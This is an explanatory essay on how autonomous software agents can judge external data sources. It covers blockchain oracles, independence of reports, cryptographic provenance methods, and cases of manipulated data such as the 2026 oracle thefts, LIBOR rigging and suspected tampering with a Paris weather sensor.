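# How autonomous agents should decide which external data sources to trust

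## Why acting on outside data is a trust problem

Autonomous agents are computer programs that act for a person or a company without waiting for approval at each step. They trade, pay invoices, settle claims and file documents. They rely on other people and machines for most of the data they need. Some of that data is wrong, occasionally because someone intended to mislead the agent.

An autonomous agent working for an insurance company might sell a foreign currency if the exchange rate drops below a set level, pay out on a life policy once a public record lists the policyholder as dead, and move the company's cash out of a bank if a news report says the bank is failing. The agent doesn't observe any of these events directly. It receives a number, a database entry and a page of text, any of which could be false even if the agent's own software works perfectly.

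*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that "a trading signal can be wrong without immediately transferring assets". A bad forecast can stay on a screen until an analyst catches it, but a bad payment may be impossible to recover. The x402 protocol already lets a program pay for a web service within the same exchange of messages that requests it. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the common protocols through which language-model agents call tools and message each other specify how two parties communicate, not whether either one deserves to be believed.

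### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers met this difficulty early. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) explains that a smart contract runs automatically when a triggering event occurs, using only what the ledger already holds. It cannot look something up on a website, because every computer on the network has to rerun the program and reach the same result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) notes that a call to an outside server would return different answers at different times. The program therefore needs an oracle, a service that fetches outside facts and writes them onto the ledger.

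The Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn proposed an oracle in 2011, using an inheritance as the example. An old man wants his grandson to have his coins when he dies. He locks them so that spending them requires signatures from both the grandson and the oracle, and he sets the condition that John Smith, born on 2 January 1950, has died. The oracle checks the condition and signs only if it holds. Hearn's *Contract* also sketches conditions based on an exchange rate and on the number of hits in a news search, which between them cover the insurance agent's three decisions fairly well.

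The oracle problem is that a program can check its own computation but not whether an outside fact it receives is true. Blockchains make the problem easy to see, but it is much older. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) defines it for any agent as the inability to know whether information from an oracle is authentic and unbiased, and finds an early case at Delphi. Greek cities sent envoys to write down the priestess's answer and carry it home. The envoy could misunderstand or falsify the answer, and Herodotus reports that Athenians bribed the priestess herself. An agent on an ordinary server is in the same position as the city, because it can query any website but has to trust whoever supplies the answer.

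Much of the evidence comes from blockchains, so a few more terms are needed. A token is a unit of value recorded on a ledger. People hold and trade tokens, and some tokens carry votes. In lending against collateral, a borrower deposits tokens worth, say, $1,000, and the contract lends up to $700 against them. If the price of the tokens falls too far, the contract sells the deposit to cover the loan. If somebody manipulates the contract's price data to value the deposit at $2,000, the borrower can take out $1,400, abandon the deposit and keep the $400 difference. A falsely low price triggers the sale of an honest borrower's deposit. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so an oracle has to determine whether it did. In 2022, decentralised finance (lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts) lost over $400 million in 41 oracle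 manipulations, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

### From the event to the agent

An oracle usually passes on data that originates elsewhere. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) describes it as the layer that queries outside sources, checks them and relays what they provide. The source is the person, organisation, instrument or market where the data originates, and the feed is the channel that delivers data from one or more sources to the agent. For the life policy, the chain is roughly this: a man dies (the event), a funeral director reports the death (the source), a public agency enters it in a register (the record), a data service passes the register on (the feed), a program merges that feed with others into one answer (the aggregator), and the agent pays.

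Someone can manipulate the event that a data source measures. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that pay landowners for carbon stored in soil. Dry soil tends to read as richer in carbon, so an owner who dries the site before the measurement earns money for carbon that is not there. Every instrument works and every report is honest, but the oracle delivers "a true reading of an engineered reality".

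Data can be wrong because an instrument drifts, a person lies or misremembers, or a clerk makes a mistake recording it. The US Social Security Administration receives more than three million reports of death a year, and its *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) puts the share of erroneous reports below one third of 1%. Even so, the Social Security Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the government, counts about 8,000 living people entered as dead each year.

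The feed itself adds risks. *DORA* (2023), a design for an oracle network, assumes that most data sources do not sign what they send, so a recipient cannot tell from the data alone whether someone changed it in transit. Data can also arrive late or not at all. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes price oracles as collecting raw prices from exchanges, cleaning and aggregating them, submitting the result to the ledger, and then updating it by a fixed rule. Between updates, the agent sees a past price. Cleaning may also remove correct data, because a value that looks like an outlier may be the first correct report of a crash. An aggregator can fail in other ways that depend on how it combines inputs, and its node operators may copy one another to save effort.

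Finally, the agent can select the wrong figure or record from good data. Caldarelli and Ornaghi make the contract's author responsible for deciding whether a live price or an average over time suits the purpose. With the death register, the equivalent mistake is matching the wrong John Smith.

### Authentic data can be false

Data is authentic if it came from the stated source and nobody altered it on the way, and accurate if it matches the fact it describes. Cryptography is good at proving authenticity but does almost nothing to prove accuracy. The oracle literature has not always been clear about this. Beniiche wrote that Provable, a service that attaches a proof of origin to whatever it fetches, "elegantly solves the oracle problem". Caldarelli (2025) answers in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that such a proof can show that nobody altered the data in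 delivery, but not that the data was true. Caldarelli is right, as the example of a weather sensor in Paris shows.

On 15 April 2026 an anonymous trader on Polymarket, a prediction market, bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The official sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which the market used, logged a sudden spike, and the trader made a profit of $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other station in the area recorded the spike, that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and that the French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering. Other traders guessed that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, and the police were still investigating at the time. If somebody did heat the sensor, a digital signature from the weather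 service would still have verified. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at a different airport, so the market still relies on one device, even though comparing stations is what exposed the spike.

Data can also be correct without being authenticated, which is common and mostly harmless. For example, an unsigned screenshot of an exchange rate offers little proof of where it came from, but the rate may well be correct.

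Whether a false reading comes from honest error or an attack also matters in practice. *A Survey of DeFi Security* (2022) divides oracle risk along similar lines, into technical problems of collecting, processing and uploading data, and social problems. Honest errors occur at a rate that does not depend on how much the agent is about to pay. An insurer that knows that fewer than one death report in 300 is wrong can absorb the mistakes as a cost of business. Attackers target large sums, so a good track record is weak evidence that a sensor will be correct when a large bet depends on it, even if it has been correct for ten years.

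Sometimes a source changes its own records on purpose. In April 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants*, the Social Security Administration began listing living immigrants as dead, with false dates of death, which invalidated their numbers and cut off their access to benefits. A White House official told Axios that the list had more than 6,300 names, and that the people on it were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records (*Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool*, 2025). The agency renamed the file from "death master file" to "ineligible master file". An agent that kept reading every entry as a death would have drawn thousands of false conclusions from authentic data, and could not have predicted these errors from the file's historical error rate.

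### Copies and independent reports

An agent can guard against errors in a source by consulting more than one. How much this helps depends on whether the sources are independent, meaning that, whatever the true answer is, an error in one does not make the same error in another more likely.

Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Suppose the insurance agent gives a 10% probability to the claim that its bank is failing, which is odds of 1 to 9. A news report then appears, of a kind that is nine times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is to multiply the odds by that ratio:

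$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies them by nine again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second outlet reprints whatever the first one publishes, then once the first report is out, the second will appear whether or not the bank is in trouble. The ratio for the second report is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

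In practice an agent will often be unsure whether it is looking at a copy. Say that each outlet, working alone, would publish the story 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and that there is some chance that the second outlet just copied the first. The figures then fall in between:

| What the agent has seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
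| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two reports, the second certainly a copy | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two reports, 50% chance that the second is a copy | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Two reports, 10% chance that the second is a copy | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Suspecting even a 10% chance of copying raises the remaining doubt from 10% to 17%. This is why methods that detect copying from the pattern of shared mistakes are useful.

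Official data is often copied. The Social Security Administration passes its death records to other federal agencies, banks and credit bureaus, so an insurer that checks a death against all three may find three matching entries that repeat one clerk's error. Sources can also share an error without copying each other, and a majority vote won't correct an error that most of them share. Song and colleagues calibrated eight models that estimate soil carbon, and seven of them gave higher readings on drier soil. Methods that ignored this credited up to 57% too much carbon under a simulated change in moisture.

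An attacker can also make one source look like several independent ones. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many to outvote or outrate honest participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem and proved how hard it is to prevent. If no trusted authority certifies identities, the only direct way to show that two remote parties are distinct is to set a task that one party could not manage alone, such as solving two computational puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ten participants, and ten reports from those identities are no better evidence than one. If the tests are not simultaneous, a single machine can pass as any number of participants. Many oracle networks that let anyone join therefore weight influence by money instead of by number of identities. They require a stake, which is a deposit that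 a reporter or voter can lose for a false report.

### What it costs to produce a false reading

When money is involved, an attacker can weigh the cost of corruption against the profit from corruption. The cost is the least the attacker must spend or forfeit to make the mechanism output a chosen falsehood, and the profit is the most that falsehood could earn. *STAKESURE* (2024) states the general rule that an attack makes economic sense unless the cost exceeds the profit.

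UMA is an oracle whose token holders vote on the facts. Its security argument starts from the assumption that anyone can corrupt a blockchain oracle "for a price", so corruption must cost more than it earns. The cost is the price of 51% of the voting tokens, and the profit is the total a liar could extract from every contract that relies on the vote. If that total is $50 million, the participating tokens need to be worth more than about $100 million.

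The estimate of an attacker's profit can be too low. *STAKESURE* counts everything an attacker could gain, including side bets on the market turmoil that follows the attack. Contracts that add up their own exposure cannot measure those bets, so the inequality can appear to hold when the attack is still profitable. The estimate of cost can also mislead, because an attacker can choose the cheapest part of the system to attack. A voting system worth $100 million gives no protection if the voters faithfully report the temperature from a sensor that anyone can heat with a hair dryer. Before acting on a reading, an agent should therefore ask who would gain if it were false, and how cheaply they could have falsified it. How sure the agent needs to be depends on what it could lose.

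### Three traditions

Three bodies of work address this question, each with different assumptions about sources. Designers of blockchain oracles tend to assume anonymous strangers who will lie whenever it is profitable, so they try to make honesty more profitable. *Decentralized Finance* (2023) describes reporters who stake assets, earn rewards for true data and lose money for false data. Work on reliability estimation, much of it called truth discovery, assumes that each source has an underlying accuracy, which an algorithm can infer from how often the source agrees with others. *Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task* (2024) applies this approach to price data. The approach requires that sources' errors be mostly unrelated, or at least that related errors can be detected. Intelligence analysts usually have far fewer sources and know more about each one, including what it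 could have seen, how it has performed before and what it might want. Their best-known tool is the Admiralty code, a two-character grade used by NATO members. It rates the source from A to F and the report from 1 to 6, so an implausible report can get a poor grade even if its source is reliable.

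## Proving where a piece of data came from

Before an agent can judge a source, it needs to know that the data came from that source. Cryptographers have devised several ways to prove this, which differ in whom they convince and who could still cheat.

### Digital signatures

A publisher that signs its data holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a message, its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. Forging a signature without the private key means solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe would take too much computing power. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that how hard such problems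 are remains an open question.

Because a signature travels with the data, an agent can verify a signed exchange rate from a stranger or an old archive as well as one that comes directly from the publisher. The agent still has to trust the publisher to be honest and to keep its signing key secret. It also needs a reliable way to learn the publisher's public key, because an attacker who gets the agent to accept the wrong key can sign false data that the agent will attribute to the publisher.

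A signature covers only what the publisher put in the message. If a central bank signed only the number 1.0842, an attacker could present it next year as the current exchange rate, or as the rate for a different currency. A useful signed reading therefore includes the quantity, the unit and the time, and the agent has to reject readings that are too old.

### Ordinary secure web connections

Most sources don't sign their data, but nearly all of them offer it over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When the agent connects to the central bank's website, the server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that web address. The server then signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The two sides also agree on temporary secret keys, which they use to encrypt everything that follows and to attach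 a short tag to each block of data. If someone along the route changes a block, its tag no longer matches.

This is enough to convince the agent itself. The agent has to trust the certificate authorities its software accepts, the bank's server, and whoever controls the web address. It doesn't have to trust its internet provider.

However, a saved copy of a TLS session can't prove to a smart contract, an auditor or the other party to a trade where the data came from. Both sides of the session hold the same temporary keys, so the agent could have written the page itself and computed correct tags for it. An agent rarely needs more than TLS when it fetches data for its own use, and the more elaborate methods are for data that someone else fetched.

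### Web sessions that others can check

TLSNotary prevents the client from forging a website's reply by splitting the connection's temporary keys between the client and a second computer, the notary. The two encrypt the request together without either seeing a whole key, and the website handles this as an ordinary connection. When the reply arrives, the client commits to it by giving the notary a fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it. The client receives the full keys only after this, when it can no longer change what it committed to. The notary signs the fingerprint, and the client can later disclose part of the reply, such as an exchange rate, while hiding other parts, such as its account number.

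DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues at Cornell described in 2020, splits the keys in a similar way but makes more use of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A customer could prove to a lender that a bank's website shows a balance above $10,000, and the lender would not learn the exact balance or the password.

If the agent acts as the notary itself, it only needs to trust the website, the certificate system and the software. If it relies on somebody else's notary, it also has to trust that the notary isn't colluding with the client, because together they can produce a valid proof of a page that never existed. Forging a proof may then take only one bribe. Requiring several notaries to sign makes forgery more expensive, as long as the notaries are independent.

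### Trusted hardware

Town Crier, an oracle that another Cornell team led by Zhang introduced in 2016, uses a chip in place of a notary. It runs inside Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that seals off an area of memory, called an enclave, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change its contents. The program opens a TLS connection to the website, checks the certificate, extracts the figure and signs it with a private key that never leaves the enclave. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running and which public key belongs to it. Users can check the attestation against Intel's keys and compare the program's fingerprint with the published code.

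The operator can switch the machine off or hold back a reply, but in theory can't alter one. The agent has to trust the website, Intel, the program, and the chip's resistance to someone with physical access to it. That resistance has proved limited. Researchers extracted attestation keys from SGX machines in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow, and another team did so in 2025 with WireTap, which needs less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with such a key can imitate a genuine enclave and sign any price.

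Real systems often require users to trust others besides the hardware maker. zkSecurity's *venture23 oracle*, an audit of an oracle for the Aleo blockchain, describes an enclave that fetches data such as the Bitcoin price from a list of exchanges. Aleo contracts can't check the type of signature that the hardware attestation uses, so a separate server checks it. The contract only verifies a signature made with a key created in the enclave and checks that this key is on an approved list. Users therefore have to trust whoever runs the server and whoever maintains the list, as well as Intel.

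### Signed photographs and video

An insurer's agent may also have to assess a photograph of a dented car. C2PA is a standard for this kind of evidence, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to the file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and claims about it, such as which camera took the picture, when, and what edits followed. If anyone changes a pixel after signing, the hash no longer matches. An editing program can add its own manifest and keep the earlier one, so the file carries a history of its changes.

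A valid manifest shows that a device or program with a certified key signed this exact file. The agent still has to trust the manufacturer, the security of the key inside the device, and the truth of the claims in the manifest. Someone may have pointed the camera at a screen, or at somebody else's car. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found that the camera, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign a picture another device had made. A missing manifest means very little, because most cameras don't create manifests and many websites strip them out.

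### Sources that sign and intermediaries that fetch

When a source signs its own data, the agent doesn't need to trust the intermediaries that deliver it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, began publishing signed prices in 2020 that anyone could post to a blockchain. If an intermediary fetches and signs the price instead, its signature proves only what the intermediary sent. The intermediary may have misread the price, changed it or been hacked.

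Intermediaries are still common because they can work with sources that don't sign their data, merge data from several sources, and keep working when one website is down. Signing also has drawbacks for the source, which has to protect its key from theft and can't deny a mistake that carries its signature.

Where the sources sign their readings, a good compromise is for the intermediary to pass on those signed readings with its own result, so that the agent can redo the calculation. An intruder at the intermediary could then delay or omit readings but could not invent any. None of these checks can detect an attacker at the source itself, such as one who has hijacked an official account.

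### Three thefts in 2026

In 2026, thieves took money from three blockchain services by getting a false price accepted as properly signed or verified.

Bonzo Lend is a lending service on the Hedera blockchain that got prices from an oracle company called Supra. On 10 July an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars, and sent Supra's contract a price roughly a trillion times too high. Within seconds the attacker borrowed about $9.05 million against the deposit. According to Bonzo's incident report, as described in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), Supra's verifier accepted the price update with a signature of all zeros, so the attacker did not steal a key or break any cryptography.

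It helps to see the mathematics. Supra uses BLS signatures, which work with points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. A signer picks a secret number $x$ and publishes the key $X = xG$, where $G$ is a fixed point. To sign a message $m$, the signer converts it to a point $H(m)$ and computes $S = xH(m)$. The verifier uses a pairing $e$, a function of two points for which $e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^{ab}$, and accepts the signature if

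$$e(S, G) = e(H(m), X)$$

With a genuine signature, both sides of the equation equal $e(H(m), G)^x$. QuillAudits, a security firm, found that the attacker's update referred to a committee of signers that Supra had never set up. The verifier should have rejected the update, but it looked up the missing committee's public key $X$ and got zero. The signature $S$ was also zero, so both sides equaled 1 for any message, and the check would have passed whatever price the update contained.

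The false price lasted 45 minutes, until Supra's next genuine update replaced it. Supra has since fixed the verifier. Bonzo could also have limited the damage with a contract that refused to lend when a price rose a trillionfold in one step, a check that doesn't depend on signatures.

Ostium, an exchange where people bet on price movements, lost $23.75 million on 15 July even though the verifier worked as designed. In its post-mortem, reported in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), Ostium blamed unauthorised access to its systems outside the blockchain and said it had found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts. The intruder used those systems to submit false Bitcoin prices through channels that the contracts already recognised. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) describes how the attacker then opened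 and closed large positions in quick succession, collecting artificial profits from a pool of other people's money.

The contracts settled each trade at whatever price arrived with an accepted signature. As Rekt's *Ostium* puts it, "There is no second opinion". The contracts would accept a false price whether an intruder had copied a signing key or got a server to use it. A simple limit on price jumps might not have helped much. The attacker began with a test position of 100 USDC, a token worth a dollar, and made about 898 USDC on it. If the position was leveraged 100 to 1, a false price move of only 9% would have been enough. Comparing the price with prices on other exchanges would have been a better defence.

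The third theft, from a blockchain called Hydration, came to light on 3 December. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, a network that carries messages between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small deposit at billions of dollars and let the attacker borrow against it. It later paused its network and offered the thief 10% of the money to return the rest. White does not explain how the forgery got through. The attacker could have exploited a faulty check, as at Bonzo, or broken into the signing systems, as at Ostium, which would need different fixes.

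In at least the Bonzo and Ostium cases, the software and servers around the signature failed. The Block sees the thefts from Bonzo and KelpDAO, another blockchain service, as part of a shift towards attacks on infrastructure outside an application's own contracts.

### The elliptic-curve warnings

The mathematics also came into doubt in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators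 of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new methods.

Most signatures today use elliptic curves or an older method, RSA. With elliptic curves, the secret is the number $x$ in $X = xG$. Both $X$ and $G$ are public, so anyone who could work out $x$ from them could sign as the key's owner.

Experts disagree about which algorithms are at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" because the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes them but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384. Hurst replies that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA, so the list would probably look the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and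 went further than Valsorda, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

On 6 December, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, warned that the elliptic curve BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", White reports. They did not explain the weakness or say what an attack would cost. One of them, Justin Drake, saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from and that held about $491 million. He thought the computing needed to forge the proof would cost far less than that.

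The BN254 warning does not settle the argument about the 256-bit curves. BN254 allows pairings, which give attackers an extra option: they can turn a problem about points on a curve into one about more ordinary numbers, for which faster methods exist. Zellic's *BN254 security level* explains that such methods had already cut the curve's estimated strength from 128 bits to about 102. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so this cut the work by a factor of about 67 million, though an attack was still out of reach. Another advance of this kind could break BN254 without affecting curves that lack pairings, which would fit the foundation's assurance that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are not affected. Hurst's caution about the other curves therefore still seems reasonable, but an agent should stop relying on BN254 now.

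This matters for data proofs because contracts use Ethereum's built-in pairing check on BN254 as their basic tool for verifying zero-knowledge proofs, according to EVM Threat Models' *Precompile Summary*. Someone can correctly fetch a web page with TLSNotary or in an enclave, then compress the evidence into a proof that a contract checks on BN254. An attacker who can forge that proof doesn't need to fetch the page. BLS-signed price feeds may have the same problem. Hedera runs Ethereum-style contracts, so Supra's verifier there probably uses BN254 too, in which case fixing the bug that accepted the all-zero signature would not be enough.

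The other methods are exposed to different degrees, depending on what they use:

| Proof of origin | Cryptography it often relies on | What a forger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | RSA or a 256-bit curve | Sign false data as the publisher |
| Secure web connection | RSA or a 256-bit curve | Impersonate the website |
| TLSNotary or DECO | The website's certificate, plus a notary's signature or a zero-knowledge proof | Invent a web session |
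| Trusted hardware | A 256-bit curve | Pass off any program as a genuine enclave |
| C2PA manifest | RSA, a 256-bit curve or a larger one | Sign a fabricated photo as a real camera |
| Contract that checks pairings | Often BN254 | Submit any price or proof |

Valsorda advises protecting secrecy first, because spies may be recording encrypted traffic to read later. An agent that reads public prices has little to hide and much more to fear from an impostor, so it should put authenticating its data feeds first. Signatures are also harder to replace than encryption. Valsorda recommends the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA where it is available, and RSA with 3072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap. An agent that accepts both old-style and new signatures is still vulnerable to forgeries of the old kind. Hurst notes that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old authority, every client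 that still trusts that authority is exposed, even if it already trusts the replacement.

Once a forger can compute a publisher's private key, they can sign a false record and backdate it to 2024. A genuine archived signature from 2024 is then good evidence only if something the forger can't fake, such as a timestamp that relies on different mathematics, shows that it existed before the key could be computed.

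Some systems can't make the change. Nobody can alter Tornado Cash's contracts, so the Ethereum Foundation could only tell users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Similarly, an agent that takes prices from an oracle contract with a permanently fixed verifier would have to stop relying on it and find another feed.

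## Authentic sources that report false things

If a thermometer reads five degrees too high, signing the reading or averaging copies of it can't correct the error, because every later step uses the same wrong number. Detecting the error requires information that doesn't come from that thermometer.

Noticing an error is sometimes not enough, because many contracts pay according to a named record rather than the underlying fact. An interest payment may depend on a published benchmark, for example, and a bet may depend on a particular map. If the record is wrong, the payment usually follows it anyway.

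Errors are also more likely when people can profit from them. Most operators of data sources choose safeguards for their original audience. An airport weather station serves pilots, who have no reason to heat its thermometer. Once strangers can win thousands of dollars by betting on its readings, some of them have a reason to tamper with it, and the station's operator may not know that the bets exist.

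### Banks that shaded their interest rates

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It set the payments on many mortgages, company loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another figure, such as an interest rate. Each day a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The *Final Notice* (2012), in which the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million, explains that the US dollar calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest of 16 submissions and averaged the other eight, a method called a trimmed mean.

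Trimming seems to make a single dishonest bank harmless, but it doesn't. Suppose that seven banks submit rates, and the calculation drops the highest and the lowest:

| | Dropped (lowest) | Averaged | Dropped (highest) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.00 | 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04, 5.05 | 5.06 | 5.03% |
| The bank at 5.00 submits 5.20 | 5.01 | 5.02, 5.03, 5.04, 5.05, 5.06 | 5.20 | 5.04% |

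The calculation discards the false 5.20, but the lying bank's submission is no longer the lowest. The honest 5.01 is now the lowest, so it is discarded and the 5.06 is included, which raises the result by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. Trimming does limit the damage. A submission of 52% would have had no more effect than 5.20%, and in a plain average of all seven banks, the 5.20 would have moved the result nearly three times as far.

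In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) estimated the effect of false reports by taking banks' real LIBOR submissions from 2005 to 2012 and raising each day's lowest figure to match the highest. One bank could have moved three-month dollar LIBOR by an average of 0.45 basis points, and three banks together could have moved it by 1.5.

Some derivatives traders at Barclays understood the trick and asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates for figures so extreme that Barclays would get "kicked out" of the average. In March 2006, one trader wrote that the desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on the following Monday's three-month rate. If those contracts paid three months' interest, each basis point was worth about $2 million. That Monday, a submitter told another trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning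 4.90% instead of 4.91%. If the other banks' figures stayed the same, the lie could move an average of eight submissions by at most an eighth of a basis point, but that was still worth up to $250,000.

The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between 2005 and 2009. It compared 111 of them with what Barclays then submitted, and about 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request. Some would have matched by chance, and the regulator described a risk that the published rate would be manipulated, which is a weaker claim than that the rate moved on a given day. But the requests leave little doubt that Barclays sometimes submitted figures its own staff thought were wrong.

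During the financial crisis, banks also had a shared motive to submit low rates, because a high submission suggested that a bank was short of cash. Barclays managers told submitters to lower their figures to avoid bad press, and believed that other banks were already submitting rates that were too low. Trimming can't correct a rate if most of the panel skews its submissions in the same direction.

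False submissions are very hard to detect from the numbers alone. Eisl and colleagues found that the highest and lowest dollar submissions were about 12 basis points apart on average, and that the banks' ranking often changed from one day to the next. A submission falsified by one basis point would not stand out from that variation. Investigators built their cases on emails and phone calls, which an agent reading the published rate cannot see.

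LIBOR submissions were also opinions, which left room to choose a convenient answer. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders accused of rigging benchmarks. One of them, Tom Hayes, admitted seeking submissions that helped his trades, but said he had kept within the range of rates at which the bank could really borrow. The court held that the judge had wrongly decided as a matter of law whether the figures were honest opinions, which was a question for the jury. It also said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. Whatever a jury would have decided, a source that reports its own judgement can favour itself for years without giving a figure that anyone can prove false.

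### False headlines from real accounts

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 140 points, or 1%. The broader S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. An agent that checked the post's source would have confirmed that it came from the AP's account. If the agent had then sold at the bottom, it would still have had its loss after the market recovered.

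On 7 April 2025, Reuters and the business channel CNBC reported a false claim without anyone hacking their accounts. Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs, and Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, gave a noncommittal answer when Fox News asked about a 90-day pause. Soon after ten o'clock, posts on X claimed he had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose several percent in under ten minutes, adding more than $2 trillion to the value of its companies. The White House then called the story fake news, and the index soon lost most of the gain.

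An agent watching that morning could have counted X, CNBC and Reuters as three independent reports, although all of them came from one garbled interview. It might also have mistaken the jump in share prices for independent confirmation, when traders were buying because of the headline.

Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries, but not for China. The headline was still false, because Hassett hadn't said what it claimed he had. The agent could still have lost money if it had bought at the peak with borrowed money, because it might have had to sell before the pause came.

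### Records that decide bets

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the fighting in Ukraine. In November 2025, Polymarket was using the map to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media reported that the map showed a Russian advance into the town, which disappeared after the bet resolved. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, which the institute removed before the next day's work began. The statement doesn't mention betting, who made the edit or why. The timing is also unclear, because 404 Media reported that the advance was on the map by the morning of the 15th.

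Bettors had put $1.3 million into that market, and some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The less likely an event seems, the more a winning bet on it pays, and the more a bettor can gain from a false record of it. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of a surprising reading if people can bet on it.

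The Paris temperature market offered long odds too. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the airport station's reading had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The station had recorded a similar spike on 6 April, when one user made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026). Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

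The French weather service told DL News that it complained to the police partly because of "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which is stronger evidence of tampering than an odd graph. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, reports in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May. Tampering is still only suspected. It was tempting because the bet paid on the day's highest temperature, so one brief spike was enough. If the bet had paid on the 24-hour average, keeping the sensor five degrees too warm for half an hour would have changed the result by only about 0.1 degrees.

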